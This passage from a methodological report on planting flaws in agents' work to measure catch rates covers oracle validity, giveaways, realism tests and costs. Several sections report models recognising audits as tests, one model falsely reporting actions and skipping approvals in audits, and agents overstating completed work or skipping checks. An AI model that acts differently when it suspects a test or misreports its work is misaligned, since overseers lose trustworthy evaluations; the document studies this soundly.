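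Suppose a customer called Ortiz had a $3,000 invoice due on 10 February 2026 and paid it on 12 March. The payment was exactly 30 days late, so Ortiz owes no fee. The tester changes the date in the bank's file to 15 March, and the monthly report now includes a $60 late fee. A receipt in Ortiz's folder still has the right date.

### Does the flaw matter, and is the oracle right?

This change matters because it creates a fee that Ortiz doesn't owe. If Ortiz had paid on 2 March and the tester had changed the date to 5 March, the report would have been the same. The tester can check whether a change affects the report by producing it from both versions of the file.

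A flaw with several parts needs a stricter check, since some parts may be harmless. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair a program without rewriting it, used models to plant the bugs and kept only those that made a test fail. For most bugs that covered several lines, the researchers also tried every partial repair. If the program passed the tests with only some of the lines restored, they discarded the bug, because it would have inflated the models' scores. A bug of four lines has 2⁴ − 2 = 14 partial repairs. A bug of 30 lines has over a billion, which is presumably why they restored only one line at a time in their longest bugs.

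The oracle can be wrong because the question it is given is too vague. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) describes a collection of 4,275 pairs of Java methods (blocks of code that each do one job), all written by Claude Opus 4.7. In each pair, one method can crash with a particular type of error and the other contains the fix. Two experienced Java programmers checked 170 of the pairs. They agreed on whether the flawed method could crash in the stated way for 91% of the pairs, but on whether the fix solved the problem for only 63%. One programmer accepted 57% of the pairs and the other accepted 28%.

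The programmers had checked whether the fixed method could still crash in that way anywhere, although each pair was meant to contain only one particular bug. Eslamloo and Roy then had three language models judge whether the fix removed the crash at the place it changed, which is a better question. The models accepted between 82.9% and 86.5% of the pairs, and any two of them agreed at least 94% of the time. However, this agreement is only between models, which could make the same mistakes.

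Running the code gives more independent evidence. GPT-5.5 wrote test programs for 500 of the pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts. In 84% of cases, the flawed method crashed at the right place and the fixed one didn't. The other pairs may still be valid. In 44 of them, the crash depended on another part of the program supplying a bad value, which the rules didn't allow GPT-5.5 to fake.

The "flawed" and "fixed" labels can even be swapped. In an earlier attempt, GPT-4o wrote pairs of methods in which the flawed one was supposed to wrongly reject an input. Of the 150 pairs, 62 were invalid, and in 59 of those only the "fixed" method raised the error, which the instructions had explicitly prohibited. Mahmud's audit of the circuit designs showed that a failed test doesn't rule out such mistakes, so someone has to confirm that the flawed version fails for the intended reason.

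### Can the agent find the flaw?

If the tester also changed the date on Ortiz's receipt, the fee would still be wrong, but the agent couldn't tell. For the same reason, He, Dong and colleagues included a fault in SSCBench only if the agent could get evidence against it in time.

A high catch rate doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient. Eslamloo and Roy took 170 real pairs of flawed and repaired methods, showed GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro single methods without the rest of the program, and asked whether each was flawed. The models were right about 69% of the time but cleared only 41% of the repaired methods. Since half the methods were flawed, the models must have flagged about 97% of those, so they seem to have flagged most methods whether or not they were flawed. Whether a value can be missing often depends on the code that calls the method, which the models couldn't see. Eslamloo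 and Roy caution that better models might do more with the same evidence, so the result doesn't prove it was insufficient.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, check this more systematically. They change an agent's computer so that its usual approach no longer works, for example by making a folder read-only. These changes are obstacles and not errors in the work, but a tester can use the same sequence of checks:

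1. A solution adapted to the change succeeds.
2. The original solution fails.
3. A capable model that doesn't know about the change succeeds at least once.
4. Its successful runs deal with the change and don't cheat.

For Ortiz's payment, a report that uses the receipt should be right, one that uses only the bank's file should be wrong, and a trial agent should find the contradiction at least once.

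The third check discards every flaw that the trial model can't find, including the subtle ones that a tester may most want to keep. Singh and colleagues ran their solver, GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort because its ability limits how hard the remaining tasks can be.

A hint avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues also ran each task with the change disclosed in the instructions, but without advice on how to handle it. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the success rates on the original task, the changed task and the changed task with disclosure, the share of the loss that disclosure recovers is

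$$\frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

If an agent succeeded 90% of the time without a change, 60% with an unannounced change and 84% when told about the change, telling it would recover 80% of the lost success. Most of the difficulty would then lie in discovering the change rather than coping with it. For a planted flaw, the tester can tell a second agent that Ortiz's payment date may be wrong and ask it to find the right one. If it succeeds using only the files available in the test, those files contain enough evidence, even if no agent has yet found the flaw unaided.

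### Is the clean control clean?

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that analyses X-ray telescope data and writes some of its own analysis tools. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a model, normally one from a different company than the model that wrote the tool. To test this procedure, Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools, such as invented values or degrees confused with radians, and prepared 69 changes without a planted defect as controls.

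The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47. But it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls (58%). A reviewer that rejected tools at that rate without noticing any planted defects would still have stopped about 27 of the 47. The tester therefore has to read the reviewer's reasons as well as count its rejections. Zhou had a language model read them, and it found that 44 of the 46 rejections named the planted defect.

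Zhou tried three GPT models as reviewers, and between them they rejected controls 113 times. Each time, they judged the tool's tests inadequate, and Zhou writes that most of these objections were to real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Many of the controls therefore had real weaknesses, even though no defect had been planted in them.

Whether such a rejection is a false alarm depends on the reviewer's job. An incomplete test may not justify a rejection if the reviewer should only stop tools that produce wrong results, but it does if the reviewer should also enforce good testing. The tester has to choose between these standards before reading the objections, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the better score.

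Reviewing only the rejected controls can also bias the result. Suppose 30 of the 40 rejections by GPT-5.6 Sol were justified. Removing those controls leaves 39, of which the model wrongly rejected 10, so the false alarm rate falls from 58% to 26%. But if 15 of the 29 accepted controls have similar weaknesses, they should be removed too, which leaves 24 controls and a false alarm rate of 42%. Someone should therefore review all the controls, or a random sample from both groups, without knowing which ones the model rejected.

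Even established reference solutions contain errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspected repairs that passed the tests but seemed to change more than necessary. In 1.9% of them, the extra change fixed a real bug in the supposedly correct program.

A single verdict can also be misleading, so repeating each item several times gives a steadier estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted one submission with a planted defect in Zhou's main test, then rejected the same submission in two later runs. The model's catch rate may also overstate its ability, because 11 of the 65 defects came from objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised in earlier work. Defects drawn from such objections can't include mistakes that no reviewer had noticed.

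### Could something give the flaw away?

The tester changed the date of Ortiz's payment to Sunday 15 March 2026, but the bank processes no payments on Sundays. An agent could notice the odd date without opening the receipt. Using Monday 16 March instead would remove this giveaway and still create the fee.

The wording of a planted flaw can also give it away. One of Zhou's automatic scans includes a search for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. The scan caught 6 of the 8 planted fabrications that contained such a phrase and none of the 6 that didn't. A tester who planted only fabrications with these phrases would greatly overestimate how well the scan detects invented data.

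Eslamloo and Roy removed all comments from their generated code, because a comment about an added check would reveal which version was the fixed one. This is safer than searching for suspicious comments, but it makes the code less realistic, since real programs usually have comments and some of them are misleading.

An agent that sees the flawed version next to the clean one can also often tell them apart by length. Programmers often fix a crash by adding a check, so the fixed version tends to be longer. In the 170 real pairs that Eslamloo and Roy collected, choosing the shorter method as the flawed one would be right about 85% of the time. Two small models they trained for this task were right only 70% and 75% of the time. An agent should therefore never see both versions in the same session, unless the comparison is part of the job, as in reviewing a proposed change.

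Editing a file to plant a flaw can leave traces elsewhere in the file. If the tester changes Ortiz's date in a spreadsheet program, saving the file may alter the format of every date. The tester should therefore put the clean control through the same steps, by changing the date, changing it back and saving the file in the same program. If a language model rewrites a paragraph to insert an error, it should also rewrite that paragraph in the control without inserting one. Both versions then contain the same traces, so an agent cannot use them to identify the flawed one. The traces may still make the agent suspect a test, so the tester should remove as many as possible.

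### Can experts tell planted flaws from real ones?

The most direct test of realism is to mix planted flaws with real ones and ask experts which are which. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports such a test with 200 faulty programs, half from its own collection and half from an older one called DebugBench. Experts with more than five years of Python experience saw each program and its task description, and guessed whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had inserted it. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.1% to 61.7%). The researchers concluded there was no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish the benchmark's bugs from natural ones.

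The bugs in DebugBench are synthetic rather than natural. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) took correct programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and told GPT-4 to insert particular types of bugs. They made the programs with several bugs by merging these single-bug versions according to a fixed rule. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), which used the same collection, describes it the same way. The appendix that reports the expert test also calls DebugBench "synthetic".

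Every bug in the experiment therefore came from a language model, and "inserted" was the right answer for all 200 programs. The experts got credit for calling a DebugBench bug natural, although that answer was wrong. The result suggests at most that they couldn't easily distinguish newer models' bugs from GPT-4's, and it provides no evidence about real bugs.

The test would have been inconclusive even if the DebugBench bugs had been natural. With 200 guesses, at least 115 must be right for the result to differ significantly from chance at the usual 5% level. Experts whose true accuracy was 55% would reach that number only about a quarter of the time, so a test this small would usually fail to detect their ability.

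An accuracy close to 50% can also conceal many obvious fakes. Suppose half of the items are planted, experts recognise a share $r$ of the planted ones with certainty, and they toss a coin for everything else. Their accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{4}$$

An accuracy of 55% then means that 20% of the planted flaws are obvious fakes. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 61.7%, the share is 47%. If the experts instead called every item real unless they recognised it as a fake, their accuracy would be $(1 + r)/2$, and the share at the upper end would still be 23%. An agent that recognised a quarter of the planted flaws as fakes, and caught 40% of the others by careful checking, would have a catch rate of 55%.

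To show that planted flaws are realistic, a tester has to decide in advance how accurately experts may identify them, then collect enough guesses to rule out higher accuracy. If the limit is 55% and the experts are right only half the time, the tester would need nearly 800 independent guesses for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval falls below the limit.

### Comparing whole collections

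A classifier can examine far more items than a few experts can. The tester trains it on some of the real and planted flaws, then has it sort the rest into real and planted. If it is right much more than half the time on equal numbers of each, the two groups differ systematically, and the tester can look for the features the classifier relies on.

A realism classifier's training and test items must not share an origin, or it could learn to recognise particular bugs instead of general signs of manufacture. Eslamloo and Roy demonstrated this danger in a related task, telling flawed methods from repaired ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their classifier scored below 0.6 when they kept all generated versions of a test bug out of the training data, and 0.83 when they allowed them in.

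If a small classifier can't recognise planted flaws, a stronger agent may still be able to. In 36 of Eslamloo and Roy's real pairs, the fix did not make the method longer. Their two small models did no better than chance at finding the flawed method in these pairs, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right more than 94% of the time.

Testers can also compare measurable properties, such as the length of the code. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

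$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{planted}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x) \right|$$

For example, if 60% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones are in methods of at most 20 lines, then $D$ is at least 0.2. Cliff's delta measures which group tends to have larger values. For a randomly chosen planted value $X$ and real value $Y$, it is

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Eslamloo and Roy used both to compare seven properties of their generated methods with those of real ones. They generated the methods with Claude Opus 4.7, giving it real examples and usually a target length. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, methods generated without the examples and targets had a median of 3 statements, compared with 9 for the real ones, and the distance was 0.63. With the examples and targets, the median rose to 9 and the distance fell to 0.20.

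For the final collection, Cliff's delta was negligible (below 0.147 in absolute value) for all seven properties, and only the number of parameters (inputs) a method takes had a statistically significant distance. However, this comparison excluded 13 of the 170 real pairs, mostly large methods that the generator had trouble imitating. With those pairs included, the distances were statistically significant for all seven properties, although delta remained small.

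The results also differ by type of error, which the overall figures don't show. For crashes caused by reading past the end of a text, delta for code length was −0.72, so a real method would be longer than a generated one in about 86% of random pairings. Other types had too few real examples to detect much. Only nine of the real pairs involved converting an object to an incompatible type, and with a sample that small, even a distance of 0.4 would not be statistically significant. Eslamloo and Roy warn against treating such results as proof of similarity.

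The generated methods reproduced the operations that caused the crash but often lacked unrelated ones. For example, generated methods that crashed because of a missing value averaged 0.07 type conversions, compared with 0.46 in the real methods. This probably makes the bugs easier to find, because there is less harmless code to read. A tester can avoid the problem by planting the bug in a real method.

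These measurements don't show whether anyone would make the mistake. Singh and colleagues had a language model judge whether each change to an agent's environment could plausibly occur in real use, and checked separately that the changed environment worked. Rating a planted flaw's plausibility and execution separately is useful too. A bank could plausibly record a payment a few days late, but dating the payment on a Sunday would be a poor execution of the idea. With a single rating for realism, the tester wouldn't know whether to change the date or choose a different mistake.

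### Comparing test runs with real work

Even a realistic flaw can look suspicious if the rest of the test doesn't resemble real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in audits for misbehaviour. In these audits, a language model called the auditor invents a situation, plays the user and writes the tool results, while the model under test responds.

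A copy of the model under test read pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ranked each pair by realism. The audit win rate is the share of pairs in which the model ranked the audit transcript as more realistic. A win rate of 50% means the model has no overall preference.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then tried to make the audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor drafted four possible actions. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the more realistic version. After two rounds, the best of the four drafts went into the audit.

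| Model | Win rate of ordinary audits | Win rate of refined audits | Misbehaviour score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Higher |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Lower |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Higher |

So the models could still usually identify the audit, at least when asked to. Many audits contained dramatic situations that seldom occur in ordinary use, which may have made them easy to identify. But the problem remained when the researchers began audits with the first message of a real coding session and compared them with the rest of that session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% even when the researchers refined the audits or ran the model inside a real coding program. The simulated user and tool results must also have contained signs of a test.

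These figures are a reason not to invent an entire work stream around a planted flaw. A single change to a copy of real work should be much harder to recognise as a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite research that continued real conversations from a certain point and found that models suspected a test about as often as in actual use.

A win rate above 50% doesn't mean greater realism, and neither does the engineers' preference for SWE-at-Scale's synthetic bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose even the ordinary audits over real use in 66% of pairs, and a longer version of the refinement raised this to 83%. The refined audits must have matched what Haiku treats as typical of real use better than real use did.

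### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects a test may check its work more carefully than usual, which raises the catch rate. But it may also take the odd date in Ortiz's record for sloppy test data and ignore it, which lowers the rate. If the agent suspects a test in a share $s$ of its runs, and its catch rates with and without suspicion are $c_s$ and $c_0$, the measured catch rate is

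$$c = s\,c_s + (1-s)\,c_0$$

Suppose an agent catches 50% of flaws in ordinary work and suspects a test in 20% of its runs. The tester will measure a catch rate of 58% if suspicion raises the rate to 90% in those runs, or 42% if suspicion lowers it to 10%. Suspicion can also change which agent looks better. A second agent that catches 40% of flaws in ordinary work, but suspects a test in half its runs and catches 90% in those, will score 65%.

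Clean controls reveal only part of this problem. If the workspace looks artificial, the agent may be suspicious in the controls too and report more false alarms. But if only the flaw looks artificial, the agent will behave normally in the controls, so the false alarm rate will not rise.

The simplest way to detect suspicion is to search the agent's reasoning and messages for it. In earlier work that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. This method misses suspicion that the agent doesn't express. When the researchers refined the audits of Claude Opus 4.7, its average score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.19 to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when asked to compare transcripts, it still ranked the audit as less realistic in 89% of pairs. Measuring voiced suspicion probably underestimates how much the agent suspects. The comparison is closer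 to an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working.

Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't measure catch rates, and their misbehaviour scores don't show which way suspicion biases results. After refinement, the scores rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5, but refinement also made the audits longer and their requests less blatant. The researchers attribute the different results to how each model responded to these changes. In the refined audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and more often skipped required approvals. That could mean it is less careful when a situation seems real, but the longer tasks also gave it more opportunities to do both.

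Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test can remove genuine catches. An agent that compares the bank's file with Ortiz's receipt may conclude that somebody planted the wrong date. Suppose it catches 40 of 100 flaws and mentions a test in 10 of those runs and in no others. Discarding the 10 runs lowers its catch rate from 40% to 33%, although it may have done the checking in all of them. The tester should find out whether the agent found the contradiction before it suspected a test. If so, the catch is valid. If it suspected a test first and then went looking for errors, it might not have caught the flaw in ordinary work.

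The tester can also measure the effect of suspicion by telling the agent in a random half of the runs that it may be in a test, without mentioning errors. If the catch rate is about the same in both halves, unspoken suspicion is unlikely to have distorted the rate much in the other runs. A large difference would mean that the measured rate depends heavily on how often the agent suspected a test, which the tester can't observe directly.

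## What does each kind of planted flaw cost?

Generating an error is often a small part of what a planted flaw costs. Testers discard many of the candidates, someone has to read those that remain, and someone has to prepare the program or documents beforehand. The cost of one usable flaw is

$$C = \frac{g + k}{y} + h + \frac{S}{N}$$

where $g$ is the cost of generating a candidate, $k$ the cost of checking it automatically, $y$ the yield, $h$ the human review per accepted flaw, $S$ the set-up cost, and $N$ the number of usable flaws that share the set-up.

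Suppose a tester wants 200 flaws in the billing program and can choose between two methods. All the figures are invented.

| | Cheap method, low yield | Dear method, high yield |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and checking one candidate | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Yield | 5% | 75% |
| Generating and checking, per usable flaw | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Human review (5 minutes at $60 an hour) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Share of the $400 set-up | $2.00 | $2.00 |
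| Total | $8.00 | $7.80 |

The expensive method costs twelve times as much per candidate but slightly less per usable flaw. Most of the cost of both methods is review. If the reviewer had to read two of the cheap method's candidates for each one accepted, review would cost $10 and the total would rise to $13.

### Mutation tools against language models

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) compared mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, with five language models on two sets of short programming problems. They counted a mutant as useful if it passed the few tests that came with the problem but failed at least one test in a much larger hidden set. An agent can't catch such a bug just by running the tests it has.

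The tool mutmut took about 2.4 seconds per candidate, but only 4% to 6% of its mutants were useful, so each useful one took 54 seconds on one set of problems and 42 on the other. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which saw the problem's tests and had to write a bug that passed them, took 7 to 12 times as long per candidate. But 81% of its mutants were useful on the first set and 73% on the second, so each useful one took only 37 and 23 seconds, respectively.

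This advantage depends on showing the model the tests. Without them, the model's yield on the first set was 12%, and it would have had to produce a candidate about every 6 seconds to match mutmut. The advantage also depends on which mutants testers accept. If they accept any mutant that fails a test, about 56% of mutmut's mutants on the first set are usable, at roughly 4 seconds each.

These figures are running times, not prices. The rule-based tool has no model fees, and Kiele and colleagues still describe rule-based techniques as the cheapest overall. But the problems were single functions with quick tests, and slower tests would favour the tool that produces a higher share of useful mutants. If testing each mutant took a minute, mutmut could need up to 23 minutes of testing per useful mutant, compared with a little over one minute for the language model.

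A high yield also saves human time. Most projects have no large hidden set of tests, so someone would have to read every mutant that passes the ordinary tests. On the first set, 305 of mutmut's mutants passed, and the hidden tests confirmed 126 of them. For GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, 147 passed and 133 were confirmed. If each mutant took 5 minutes to read, a confirmed fault would take about 12 minutes of reading for mutmut and 5.5 for the language model, far more than the running time of either. The reading time per real fault is probably lower, because some of the unconfirmed mutants are real faults too. One of the researchers read 65 unconfirmed mutants by Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged 49 to be real bugs that the hidden tests had missed.

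### Prices per bug

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed prices. Asking a model to put a bug into a function cost 0.38 cents per candidate in April 2025, and 56% of candidates were usable, so each usable bug cost about 0.7 cents. Having the model rewrite the function from its description cost more, about 11 cents per usable bug, because the model had more to write and often got the function right. These prices cover only the model's fees, not the computer time for running the tests, and nobody reviewed the bugs one by one.

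Published prices per bug can understate the cost of a usable bug. For the web framework Flask, Yang and colleagues report $0.00613 per bug, which is the $2.47 they spent divided by all 402 candidates. Only 267 were usable, so each usable bug cost about $0.009.

Fixed rules cost nothing in model fees, but some broke tests far more often than others. Swapping the two branches of a condition broke a test 49% of the time, compared with 2% for shuffling the order of the functions in a class. The rate also tended to be lower in projects with fewer tests, because a bug in untested code doesn't make any test fail.

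### When checking is the main expense

Checking a planted bug can take far longer than writing it. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to plant bugs in five parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Writing each bug took about 16 seconds, including retries, but simulating the circuit to see whether the bug had any effect took 6.4 minutes on average (8.4 in the paper's table of results). Even a model that wrote bugs instantly would have saved only about 4% of the combined time.

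The paper reports that BugGen produced 17.7 usable bugs an hour, over five times as fast as an expert working by hand, which implies at most about 3.5 an hour for the expert. Most of this advantage came from running the five parts in parallel, since BugGen averaged only 4.1 bugs an hour when it worked on one part at a time. The expert's speed also seems to be an estimate rather than a timed result.

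Jasper and colleagues report success for 94% of bugs within two retries, but only 56% on the first attempt. The 56% is the better measure of yield, because each retry requires another round of generation and checking. Retries also don't necessarily reduce the work per flaw. When Kiele and colleagues allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro two retries, it produced a useful mutant for 163 of 164 problems instead of 130. But it wrote 203 candidates, and its yield per candidate hardly changed (80%, up from 79%).

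Checking a candidate flaw in BuggyMLE's machine-learning programs means training a model. Wu and colleagues needed 1,068 runs to test the planted changes one by one for the hardest level alone. In their original set, 73% of the changes affected the competition score, but only 34% did so and also had one of the two highest ratings for realism. Requiring both means testing about twice as many changes for each usable flaw.

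Prices for bugs that agents make while adding features are harder to find. In 2025, Sonwane and colleagues collected such bugs with FeatAdd, using Claude Sonnet 4. The changes averaged 4,376 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), compared with 435 when they asked the same model for bugs. The agent therefore writes about ten times as much text per bug, in addition to everything it reads. The cost per bug will also rise if better agents introduce such bugs less often.

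### Expert hours

The best cost figure for replayed errors comes from the software project Flask. SWE-bench examined 2,434 proposed changes to Flask and got 11 usable tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that this took 38 hours of human work, or about 207 minutes per task, which would cost about $207 at $60 an hour. Much of the work was finding out how to install and test old versions of Flask. Agents can now do part of this, as in the system that Shi and colleagues built.

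Reversing an old fix in the current code is much cheaper, because every bug can use the same installation. Simply undoing the fix usually fails because the surrounding code has changed, so Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the affected files. This cost 5.5 cents per candidate, or about 16 cents per usable bug. In a trial, the method recreated 92 of 100 real tasks from Django.

Expert time is probably the main expense for altered documents too. Suppose an accountant takes 15 minutes to check that an alteration like Bell's late fee contradicts the invoice and nothing else in the report, and rejects one alteration in four. Each accepted flaw then takes 20 minutes of review, or $20 at the same hourly rate. Strict filters add to the cost. If writing and filtering an error cost 50 cents, and the filters passed 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's, as in the FLAWS benchmark, each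 error that passed would cost about $7 from GPT 5 and $1.30 from Gemini.

Changing a tool's reply takes almost no computing, but someone has to invent a plausible fault for each task and make sure the agent can get evidence against it. Altering a step in a recorded run takes more computing, because an agent has to redo every later step. Harvested attempts don't have to be generated, so nearly all the work is in labelling them correctly.

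In the table below, dashes mark missing figures, not zero cost. Human time excludes set-up shared by many flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Yield | Fees or running time per usable flaw | Human time per usable flaw | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, fails an existing test | 40% | No model fees | – | Yang and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Fixed rule, passes the basic tests | 4–6% | 42–54 seconds | – | Kiele and colleagues, September 2026 (mutmut) |
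| Requested bug, fails an existing test | 56% | 0.7 cents | – | Yang and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Requested bug, passes the basic tests | 73–81% | 23–37 seconds | – | Kiele and colleagues, September 2026 (GPT-5.1 Codex Mini) |
| Function rewritten from its description | 35% | 11 cents | – | Yang and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Requested bug in a circuit | 56% at first attempt | 16 seconds of writing, 6.4 minutes of checking | – | Jasper and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o mini) |
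| Agent's bug in a machine-learning program | 73%, or 34% if also realistic | – | – | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Bug from adding a feature | – | – | – | Sonwane and colleagues, October 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Altered document | 7% (GPT 5), 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – | – | Xi and colleagues, 2025 |
| Altered tool reply, file or recorded step | – | – | – | – |
| Old fix reversed in current code | 34% | 16 cents | – | Yang and colleagues, April 2025 |
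| Old mistake in its original setting | 0.5% of proposed changes | – | 207 minutes | Yang and colleagues, April 2025 (Flask) |

### A place to run the test

A tester needs a working copy of a program before planting bugs in it. For each of their 128 projects, Yang and colleagues spent about 8 minutes of manual work and $1.25 on an agent that installed the software. If labor costs $60 an hour, the set-up comes to $9.25 per project. Spread over 390 bugs, which was roughly their average per project, this adds about 2 cents to each bug. If the tester wants only 50 bugs, it adds about 18 cents to each, far more than a requested bug itself costs.

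These were popular public packages, and the researchers kept only those where more than 80% of the existing tests passed. A company's billing program may need a stand-in for the bank's system, a mail server that sends nothing to customers, and realistic payment data, which could easily take days to set up.

Some set-up work is also wasted. Wu and colleagues excluded 16 of the 200 projects they had prepared for training because every recorded repair showed signs that the program had access to the answers it was supposed to predict.

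Replaying old mistakes takes extra storage, since each may need its own version of the software. The environments for the 50,000 bugs in SWE-smith take up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that giving each bug its own environment, as SWE-bench does, would take 50 to 150 terabytes.

### Keeping the answers secret

Some cheap collections of bugs need more work before they can be used to test agents. Yang and colleagues made their bugs to train agents, and they warn that the tests that detect each bug are still in the project when the agent works on it. A tester would have to remove those tests and check that nothing else gives away the solution. In BuggyMLE, the software that runs the agent deletes the answer files before the agent starts.

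The same precautions apply to documents. If the tester keeps a list of planted errors on the company's shared drive, an agent that searches the drive for Ortiz's name may find the altered payment date listed beside the correct one. Backups and earlier versions of the bank's file can also reveal the change. So the tester has to check what the agent can read each time the agent's access changes.

### Removing the flaw afterwards

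Suppose the agent doesn't notice the wrong date and charges Ortiz $60. If the test used a copy of the work, the tester deletes the copy, but the company pays for a second run to produce the real report. If the test used the live files, the tester has to restore the bank's file, correct the report, cancel the invoice, and remove the wrong date from any notes the agent will use in April.

With invented figures, suppose that cleaning up takes 10 minutes per flaw at $60 an hour, and that one flaw in 100 slips through and costs $500 to put right. The expected cost of removal is then

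$$\$10 + 0.01 \times \$500 = \$15$$

per flaw. A copy is cheaper whenever the extra run costs less than that, and it spares customers the mistake. Airports avoid most of this cost, because a projected bomb exists only in the X-ray image.

### Replacing flaws that no longer work

Wu and colleagues write that hand-built benchmarks become too easy within months as models improve. Frequent replacement matters most for expensive flaws. A replayed mistake that costs $207 comes to about $10 per test if it lasts for 20 tests, but the full $207 if its answer leaks after the first. A requested bug costs less than a cent, so it can be discarded after one test, but each replacement needs its own review.

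The cost of replacing a flaw depends on why it stopped working. If its answer leaked, the tester can make another with the same method and set-up. If agents have become better at finding such errors, the new ones have to be harder to find, which usually means discarding more candidates. If agents have learned to recognise traces that the method leaves, new flaws made the same way will have those traces too, so the tester has to change the method and may have to pay for part of the set-up again.

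## Which mistakes does each kind cover, and how should the kinds be combined?

No single kind of planted flaw covers everything that agents get wrong. Mutation operators only change code, for example, and an old bug fix rarely shows whether anyone followed instructions. The table below rates how well six kinds cover the mistakes that agents make in practice. Nobody has measured this coverage directly, so the ratings are judgements based on how testers make each kind. "Good" means testers can produce typical examples and know the right answer, and "partial" means they can produce only some versions or need to tailor each one.

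| Mistake | Mutants | Requested errors | Agents' own errors | Altered documents | Altered tools, files or steps | Past bug fixes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic, or broken neighbouring behaviour | partial | good | good | none | none | good | A mutant changes one expression and can't imitate a badly chosen algorithm |
| Missing part | partial | partial | good | partial | partial | partial | Something else has to show what is missing |
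| Misread request | none | partial | good | none | partial | none | The tester needs the original request |
| False belief about code or data | none | partial | good | partial | good | partial | An outdated reply or a misleading name can cause the belief |
| Broken instruction | none | partial | partial | none | good | none | The evidence is in the instructions and the trajectory |
| Exceeding the request | none | none | partial | none | partial | none | A tester can only create the opportunity |
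| Wrong command, path or target | none | partial | partial | none | good | none | An outdated path or an altered step reproduces it |
| Skipped or inadequate check | none | none | partial | none | good | none | The finished product may be correct |
| Building on an unnoticed error | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | One early flaw doesn't imitate several that build up |
| False or overstated claim | none | partial | good | good | partial | none | A reviewer has to compare the claim with the trajectory |

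A company that saves its agents' sessions can replay any mistake in the table, but only if someone has discovered it.

Requested errors tend to be less varied than the table suggests. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), 46% of the models' errors were wrong conditions and 22% were boundary errors. Real students' errors were more varied, with 28% fitting none of the named categories. Annotators still rated the models' errors as more plausible, much as engineers had preferred SWE-at-Scale's synthetic bugs to real ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' errors in mathematics form tighter clusters than people's. These comparisons are with human errors, and agents' own mistakes may also be less varied than people's.

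Giving the model a list of error types helps. For *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 worked through a list of error categories and wrote an error for each one that applied to a mathematical statement. Of about 70,000 candidates, 52,521 passed the checks. This method can still miss any type that isn't on the list.

### Four hard cases

**Omissions.** *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows that a test can overlook a skipped check. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 trajectories in which the agent had been made to skip a laboratory check. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, a majority of language model judges detected 87%, and the checker and judges together detected 97%.

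Agents also skip such checks on their own. In 9 of 587 ordinary runs that the grader accepted, the agent was right to order nothing but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this. To plant the same mistake in the billing work, a tester could remove the step where the agent opens the bank's file and leave the correct report unchanged. The answer key then has to list the steps the agent should have taken, because the report contains no error.

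**False reports of completed work.** To test a reviewer, a tester can edit a report to make it false. To test a working agent, the tester can only create a situation that might lead to a false report, such as a check that fails. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what it had achieved, most often by claiming that something was complete when a part was missing. Only 4% misstated what the agent had done or when. A planted report of a test run that never happened is therefore unusual, though the sample may undercount invented actions if users find them harder to challenge.

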